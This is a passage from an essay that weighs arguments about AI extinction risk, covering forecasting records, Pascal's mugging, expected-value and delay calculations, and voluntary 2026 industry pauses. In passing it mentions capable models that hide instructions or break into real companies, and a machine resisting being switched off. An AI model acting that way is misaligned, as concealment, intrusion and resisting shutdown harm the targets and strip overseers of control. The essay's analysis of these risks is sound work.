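This is a good reason to be less impressed by the number of believers and the polish of their case, but it doesn't show that the case is wrong. Most evolutionary biologists also found evolution convincing before they joined the field. Selection affects sceptics too, since someone who finds the subject silly and stops reading will stay a sceptic without having tested the arguments. The community has also sometimes paid for criticism. Pope's attack on the comparison with evolution, for example, won its prize from a foundation that spends heavily on AI risk.

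Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, made a harsher accusation in 2019 when she called the belief that AGI would arrive soon a scam. She meant that people had incentives to mislead others and often themselves, not that everyone was consciously lying. Companies can raise money by promising rapid progress, and warnings sound more important if the danger is close.

Critics replied that one could write an equally persuasive essay about almost any belief. Many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, so they had a reason to sound cautious. Universities and charities have mixed incentives, because people need more advice about a technology that is both promising and dangerous. Taylor accepted that there was also pressure towards mainstream views, which then meant expecting AGI later.

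About six years later, one participant in that discussion said they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical importance. The enthusiasts, whatever their incentives, had been broadly right that people were underrating it. People's motives are a reason to check their claims more carefully, but they matter very little as evidence once someone has checked.

Secrecy is a harder problem because it prevents checking. A researcher may have a private reason for expecting AGI soon and fear that publishing it would help someone build it. An outsider can't distinguish this researcher from one who has no good reason. A commenter on Taylor's essay suggested that such researchers publish their estimate and say roughly how much of it depends on what they are withholding, so that readers could discount it accordingly. The problem has become more serious since then. METR's estimate of how quickly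 Anthropic is advancing relies on evidence the public can't see.

### Judging an idea by its believers

In a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski offers a way to avoid the arguments altogether. He imagines visitors in robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years, and who persuade you completely after an hour of conversation. Their case is irrefutable if you judge it from the inside, on its merits, but from the outside you can see that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all your experience suggests that they belong to a cult.

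Cegłowski thinks the fear of AI looks bad to outsiders too. He calls it a religion for people who don't believe in God, with an all-powerful being, an approaching end of the world, several routes to immortality and an urgent need for money. He also complains that enthusiasts admire one another for reaching outlandish conclusions. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarized the talk sympathetically in June.

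Some of these features are poor evidence because they would be present even if the danger were real. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, the people who spotted it would also talk about the end of the world, insist that everyone act now and ask for money. The admiration for outlandish ideas is more informative because it could push a group's beliefs away from the truth. A reader who notices it should trust the group's consensus less.

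Other criticisms of the people involved are even weaker. A writer in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* distrusts Yudkowsky partly because he wrote a bad retelling of Harry Potter, and distrusts the field partly because Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, was one of its most generous funders. Taking his money may suggest poor judgement about people, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off.

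Cegłowski's best outside objection was that nobody could test any of this, and he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered his arguments point by point but could offer little experimental evidence at the time. Researchers can now study capable models that hide instructions or break into real companies. These cases don't show what a superintelligence would do, but they give readers evidence to consider besides chains of reasoning and the character of the people who produce them.

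The believers have also changed, and now include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In 2018 Hinton was still saying that AGI was nowhere close. In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and Bengio also turned to safety. Neither man owed his career to LessWrong, and both were warning about technology that had made them famous, so Sempere's selection effect and Taylor's incentives explain their views less well. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, thinks the fear is misguided, so the standing of Hinton and Bengio is a reason to consider the worry but not enough to settle whether it is right.

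MIRI also points to concern among governments. US senators held a forum on "doomsday scenarios", the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of researchers' alarm about an existential threat, and a report commissioned by the State Department warned that losing control of AI could threaten human extinction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guterres was passing on what researchers had said, and counting his concern as well as theirs counts the same opinion twice.

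### The record of failed prophecies

People have predicted the end of civilisation many times, and so far they have been wrong. The most careful recent version of this objection is Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). After the First World War, politicians such as Stanley Baldwin expected bombing to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The bombing came, but the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Four years later *The Limits to Growth* warned that the world would run out of raw materials and poison itself.

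Landau-Taylor sees a common pattern in predictions of catastrophe. Thinkers correctly describe something that could destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, usually with caveats, which campaigners and film-makers leave out. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest. In his view the mistake is the jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", which is close to what Goertzel said about the Scary Idea. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs its own assessment, so the pattern is a reason to demand a complete argument about AI but does not refute that argument.

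The list of failures also leaves out warnings that people should have listened to. Doctors were right about the dangers of tobacco and lead in petrol, and many people died because others ignored their warnings. Some supposed failures were not predictions of doom. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world. A writer who searched for examples found Victorian doctors worrying that train journeys drove passengers mad, but nobody predicting the end of the world.

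Other disasters failed to arrive because people prevented them, which can make a successful warning look like a false alarm. Landau-Taylor himself describes how rich countries forced industry to clean up in the 1970s, and how manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Programmers spent years before 2000 repairing software so that it could handle dates in the new century, and when little went wrong, many people decided the problem had been imaginary.

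Risk proponents also reply that nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. Every generation that examines the record will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the danger was large or small. On this view, we cannot infer the size of the danger from our survival.

That reply is too strong. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and hears all of them miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, a long run of survival may be some evidence that the dangers were small, though philosophers disagree about how much. The reply also applies only to prophecies of total extinction. A famine that killed a billion people would have left billions of witnesses, so we can fairly judge Ehrlich by his record.

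A related complaint is that people warn about each new AI model, and each one turns out to be fine. Alexander compares this to a man taking larger and larger doses of an unfamiliar drug. A friend warns him before each dose that it might be dangerous. The man survives 100, 250 and 500 milligrams, decides that the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 and dies.

The story assumes that a fatal dose exists, which the sceptic doubts, but a calculation can allow for that doubt. Suppose the dose is raised in ten steps. There is a 50 per cent chance that the drug is harmless at every step, and a 50 per cent chance that one step, equally likely to be any of the ten, will kill. At the start, the chance that the drug is dangerous is 50 per cent and the chance that the next dose kills is 5 per cent. After five safe doses, the first chance has fallen to 33 per cent, but the second has risen to nearly 7 per cent.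 The sceptic is therefore right to become less worried overall, even though the friend is also right to be more worried about the next dose.

Risk proponents have also made a prediction that failed. In 2001, Yudkowsky's institute expected to build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in 2022. Yudkowsky now avoids giving dates, which is more honest than false precision but also makes him harder to prove wrong.

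### Not knowing is no reason to feel safe

Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the fallacy of reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Some people reason this way about AI, and Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who came close to it in 2023. Cowen argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that every detailed future for AI is a distant possibility, and that society should therefore "take the plunge".

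He asks readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Nobody would be comforted by not knowing what it was going to do. If someone listed a hundred possible outcomes, from trade to missionary work, and only one was the death of all humans, that wouldn't make the danger 1 per cent. There is no reason to think the outcomes are equally likely, and adding more harmless ones to the list wouldn't make anyone safer.

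Cowen could instead start by comparing AI to earlier inventions. Alexander responds by comparing it to the arrival of a more capable species. He says a more intelligent human-like species has appeared about a dozen times, and its predecessor has died out every time. This example is weaker than he suggests, because some of those predecessors gradually evolved into their successors, and modern humans interbred with Neanderthals. LessWrong users call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis", and settling the dispute requires an argument for preferring one comparison to the other.

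Alexander goes too far when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 per cent, because the answer then depends on how one asks the question. A person with no information would have to give 50 per cent to each of "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". At most one of these can happen, so total uncertainty is no more a reason for a high number than for a low one.

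Cowen's better point, which Alexander largely passes over, is that destruction is easier to imagine than a working future, so people who think about AI for a long time may talk themselves into pessimism. If disaster feels more likely after a reader has spent an hour picturing it, but they found no new evidence, they should discount the feeling.

### Whom to believe

The groups whose estimates a non-expert might adopt disagree widely, and each knows a different part of the subject. Machine-learning researchers understand how the systems work, but few have studied what happens if one escapes control. Safety researchers have studied that, but many chose the job because they were already worried. Superforecasters are good at avoiding overconfidence about the next few years, but they have no track record on events that happen only once.

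Their forecasts of AI progress do have a track record, and most of the errors have been underestimates. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI would achieve on difficult competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. They expected about 13 per cent, and the result was 50 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had also thought this unlikely, but he gave it a higher probability than either group did.

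The wider field has done no better. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers thought it 50 per cent likely that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060. By the 2024 survey, that date had moved to 2042. An estimate that shifts 18 years in about two and a half years can't have been very reliable, and the new date may be wrong too. In 2026 FRI reported that recent test results suggested the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

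Individual sceptics have made similar mistakes. A person quoted in *AI 45 to be determined* points out that Hanson lost a bet that GPT language models would bring in less than a billion dollars. The same person had expected more revenue than Hanson did, but also underestimated it.

The worried came closer in forecasting AI progress, but that mostly bears on only the first of the four claims in the argument, that AI can come to exceed human ability. It doesn't test whether an AI would have dangerous goals or whether people could stop it, so it doesn't show that the worried are probably right about extinction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, which looks much more plausible than it once did, yet he expects the result to be wonderful. When FRI checked the tournament's short-range forecasts in 2025, it found no clear link between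 people's accuracy and how much long-term risk they expected.

Waiting won't do much to show which of the low estimates was right either. The superforecasters' median estimate implies a 99.62 per cent chance that AI won't have killed everyone by 2100, and the AI experts' implies a 97 per cent chance. The ratio is about 1.03, so survival until then would be almost no evidence about which group had been right. It would count heavily against someone who had put the chance of extinction at 90 per cent.

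The errors about progress still matter to people whose low estimates depend on slow progress. The FRI panel put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. Someone who accepts those figures and thinks rapid progress 20 per cent likely should put the overall risk at 3.6 per cent. If they come to think rapid progress 70 per cent likely, their estimate should more than double, to 7.6 per cent, even though they still accept the panel's figures.

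### Testing one claim at a time

A reader can often judge one claim better than the whole argument. The claim they doubt most is a good place to start, because if it's false, the others may not matter. For example, a reader who finds the case for doom plausible except for the assumption that AI will keep improving could look for a result that the two sides predict differently, preferably by a particular date.

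*My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's post on LessWrong, helps non-experts because it makes predictions they can check later. It predicts that by 2027 people will broadly acknowledge that language models have stopped improving much, and will be discussing what should replace them. A critic complained that much of the post just said AGI would take longer than 2027, which he believed too, and asked for the date by which the sceptic thought it 50 per cent likely. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that won't settle their disagreement. The prediction about language models is a much better test, because the two sides disagree about it. The rise in METR's time horizons and in ARC-AGI scores during 2026 counts against the sceptic so far.

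Before seeing a result, the reader should decide how much it would change their mind. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will keep improving, and that a certain result is four times as likely if it does as if it doesn't, seeing that result should raise their estimate to 50 per cent. Choosing the numbers early makes it harder to explain the result away.

It also helps to ask each side what would change its mind. A sceptic who dismisses every new ability as mere imitation isn't really making a prediction, and neither is a proponent who treats both good and bad behaviour as signs of a hidden goal. In either case, the person's confidence is no guide to whether the claim is true.

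Some claims can't be tested early. If Yudkowsky is right that the decisive failure comes only when a system is strong enough to defeat humanity, some of the evidence will come too late to use. That isn't his fault, but readers don't have to share his confidence. They can keep a wide range of probabilities for that claim and look for a way to test the next claim they doubt.

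## If the probability is small, is the risk still worth acting on?

A reader can find the argument for doom unconvincing and still want to reduce the risk, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Whether an action is worth taking depends on how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, how much the action would lower the risk, and what else the action would do.

### Expected deaths

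The usual way to weigh a small probability against a large loss is expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose someone gives AI a 0.15 per cent chance of killing everyone by 2100, which is close to the median answer of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 12 million expected deaths. This figure is an average over two outcomes, one in which AI doesn't wipe out humanity, which is almost certain on this estimate, and one in which it kills everyone. The average is useful because it puts an unlikely catastrophe on the same scale as ordinary causes of death. About 12 million people die worldwide every ten weeks.

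Expected deaths measure the size of the problem, but the value of a programme to address it depends on how much the programme reduces the risk. However large the danger, a programme that had no effect would save nobody. Cutting the risk by a tenth would save 1.2 million lives in expectation.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending. They consider AI together with nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, they put the average American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade at about 1 per cent. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.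 They then propose a package of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years:

1. The package lowers the chance of a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so this saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. The lowest value the US Department of Transportation puts on saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit worth $1.27 trillion.
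4. Discounting that by 7 per cent a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid relying on concern for future generations, and their argument doesn't require it because about four-fifths of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots". If losing the future is overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept almost any sacrifice by the living for a tiny reduction in the risk. It might take money from pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. Voters would soon remove such a government.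 Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much and might keep voters' support.

The calculation has two weak points. First, nobody has measured the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to judge whether the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Second, most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, so the package could pass the test even if the AI part were useless.

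The AI part can be tested separately. On the same cautious figures, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 0.15 per cent by 2100, spread evenly, would put it at about 0.02 per cent for the next decade. For them, the money would have to remove about 8 per cent of the decade's risk. That is a fairly low bar, but someone who thinks safety research achieves nothing would say the spending doesn't meet it.

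### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a tiny probability by a vast stake can lead to absurd choices. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. Mathematical notation can express in a few symbols a number too long to write out with all the material in the universe, so the stranger can raise the stakes much faster than the story becomes less believable. Someone who acted on expected value alone would pay, and would then have to arrange their whole life around whichever threat came with the biggest number. Yudkowsky would not pay, but admitted he could not satisfactorily explain why.

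Bostrom (2009) used a smaller probability in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims he can use magic to give the philosopher Blaise Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will do so at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one for the wallet, and Pascal hands it over. If he had given a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

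One response to the mugger is to limit how much any outcome can matter, so that beyond some point extra happy days add almost nothing. Another is to object that the mugger has given no evidence that paying makes the reward more likely than refusing does. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer.

Critics say that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, because its supporters ask for money to prevent something improbable and enormous. Risk proponents answer that their probabilities aren't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction was within a decade, gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent. None said the chance was one in a sextillion but worth acting on anyway. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* puts the boundary at around one in 10,000 and argues against dismissing any likelier risk as a mugging.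 A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths among people now alive, so the argument doesn't need astronomical numbers.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks this reply misses the point because what matters is the chance that an action makes a difference. If a coin already in the air will decide whether everyone dies, the risk is 50 per cent, but it would still be foolish to pay a stranger who claims he can change how it lands. Thornley thinks AI safety is different because one person's chance of averting a catastrophe isn't that small. A LessWrong commenter replied that people are usually arguing about what society should do, and that if society could greatly reduce the risk, a high p(doom) is enough to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging.

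An individual's share of a large effort will always be small. Suppose 10,000 people together cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each has contributed a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, which still saves 8,200 lives in expectation. *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs* argues that such an effort would be Pascalian only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of working. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, compares the individual's position to voting, or to joining other researchers in the search for a malaria cure. A vote in a large election may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that a rule against acting on such chances would rule out voting for the good of the country.

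Sceptics have a better objection, that the 1 per cent is invented. No civilisation we know of has built superintelligence, so the figure can't come from how often doing so ends in disaster. People are bad at telling 1 per cent from one in a million when they have never seen the event, and "1 per cent" may only mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If that were enough to justify acting, anyone could demand money by telling a frightening story that nobody can rule out.

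A government that discards the number and ignores the risk is still acting as if the risk were very small. It makes more sense to discount the number for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the worriers are badly wrong and the true risk is one in 100,000, and a 10 per cent chance that 1 per cent is about right. Their overall estimate is 0.1 per cent, or about 8 million expected deaths. A sceptic can object that the 10 per cent is invented too. But a figure near zero would be hard to defend when most surveyed AI researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or more, support that the mugger's claim in Pascal's mugging lacks.

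The objection applies more strongly to claims about what an action would achieve. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, and readers have even less evidence to check it against than they have for p(doom).

### The case against acting

Some people think that nothing useful can be done yet, since nobody can test safety measures on a machine that doesn't exist. Karnofsky objected to MIRI's early theory for much the same reason. The objection is weaker now that researchers have capable models to study, but it still partly holds. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can examine the real system and get its help. If so, a month of work then may be worth much more than a month now. That is a reason to save some money and political goodwill for later,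 though the researchers will need training before then.

Others worry about neglecting the harm AI already does, such as fraud and chatbots that flatter vulnerable people. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat "speculative" risks as a separate category with lower priority, and AI Futures Project lists this among its main disagreements with them. A risk is speculative when the evidence for it is poor, but it may still be large. Legislators' time is scarcer than money, since $1 billion a year is a tiny part of American federal spending, while a bill about superintelligence could crowd out one about fraud. Some measures, such as outside audits and compulsory incident reporting, would help with both present harms and speculative risks.

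Worse, people trying to make AI safe may speed up its development. DeepMind's founders met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through an event run by Yudkowsky's institute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence its approach to safety. Training models on human feedback, a technique that safety researchers helped develop, also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) adds that selfish developers who value their own survival would accept larger gambles than humanity should. If a safety technique makes them willing to deploy sooner, it may not reduce the total risk.

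This objection could reverse the calculation. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is only 0.002 points, a fifth of the reduction its supporters hope for. At even odds, the expected benefit would be zero. Supporters of a project should therefore explain why it helps safety more than capability, which is easier for some projects, such as testing finished models for dangerous behaviour.

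Restrictions on AI could also concentrate power. Expensive licences favour large companies, and a ban needs inspectors with the authority to look inside data centres. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would move the work into the military, where it would be less open, and that strict enforcement could make the future more totalitarian. Doing nothing could also concentrate power, because a company that got far ahead in an unregulated race would have an enormous amount of it. The risk of concentrating power is a strong argument against badly designed restrictions but a weak one against research.

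Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, argues more broadly against stopping technology out of fear. He says people can imagine fatal consequences for almost any invention, and our ancestors would have remained hunter-gatherers if they had been this afraid of farming. That is a fair criticism of a permanent ban. But his list of inventions that might kill us all also includes nuclear weapons, which governments restrict tightly while still allowing physics research.

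### What a year's delay would cost

Slowing AI down delays whatever good it would do. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where refusing the operation is also dangerous.

If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6.2 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of extinction by 6.2 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.08 percentage points. Other assumptions give very different answers.

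| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent 1% of deaths | 0.008 percentage points |
| AI would prevent 10% of deaths | 0.08 |
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.76 |
| AI would prevent 10% of deaths, but each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.02 |
| AI would prevent 10% of deaths, and future people together matter nine times as much as everyone now alive | 0.008 |

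Caring about future people makes delay look better, because they would lose far more from extinction than from a year's wait. But humanity could also die out from something else while it waits. In Binder's model, waiting is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk from AI faster than other dangers add up. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 3 per cent over a century, or 0.03 per cent a year. If a safe superintelligence would end that danger, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile, even for someone who cared only about humanity's survival.

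Bostrom considers only people now alive, and assumes much larger benefits than preventing a tenth of deaths. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately, rather than never, increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

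Bostrom also calculates how long to delay launching AI while researchers make it safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his basic formula gives an optimal wait of about eight months, or no wait if the risk starts at 5 per cent.

These short delays depend heavily on a simplification. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies each year, to get an average of 40 years of remaining life. The true figure is 62 million out of 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 per cent, because most people are young enough to survive a short delay. With the true rate in his formula, the recommended wait rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less after adjusting for an ageing population. Someone can therefore share Bostrom's optimism about medicine and his focus on the living, and still support a long delay.

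The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the position Bostrom argues for as accelerationist and abhorrent. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper as a case for speed and ignore its caveats. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and would not necessarily endorse that view overall. His conclusion is more cautious than the 97 per cent figure suggests. He would move quickly towards AGI and then consider pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, the stage at which he thinks each month of delay would add the most safety.

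### Which action for which belief?

Someone who puts the risk at 0.15 per cent can reasonably support research and monitoring, which are cheap. They can also support resilience to disasters such as pandemics, even if they think AI will never be dangerous. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they consider would cost. Vaccines and early detection would also help if someone used AI to design a virus.

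A general slowdown is harder to justify. If a year's delay has to cut the risk by 0.08 percentage points, it would have to remove about half the risk for someone who starts at 0.15 per cent, about a thirteenth for someone who starts at 1 per cent, and less than a hundredth for someone who starts at 10 per cent. So people with moderate estimates can support a slower pace without expecting doom, provided they think the extra time would reduce the risk somewhat.

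Justifying a ban requires a higher estimate of the risk, because the deaths AI would have prevented add up over time. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a 50-year ban would result in about 310 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the chance of extinction by nearly 4 percentage points to make up for them. Counting only people now alive, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could justify the ban if they expected it to work, but someone who puts it at 0.15 per cent could not.

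MIRI's leaders put the risk far above that level. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban could avoid the military loophole, but would be the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. He prefers that a leading developer pause and spend its lead on safety, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, which at present takes only a few months.

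The pauses of 2026 were voluntary and short, and mostly followed the break-ins and other incidents of that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its training in August, and says the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that a company can stop when it has a specific reason, but not that it would accept falling behind its competitors.

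Others asked for something broader. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving, but they can't slow it down by themselves.

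Not everyone who opposes a slowdown denies the danger. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Leaving such delays to each company works if every developer is careful, but a careless one gains an advantage whenever others wait. CBS News reported that President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with no legal force, covering internal controls and outside auditors.

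Many opponents fear that if America slowed down, China would overtake it. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were level, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Axios reported that in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. These could help them warn each other of an accident, but a joint pause would also require each side to let the other check what it was doing.
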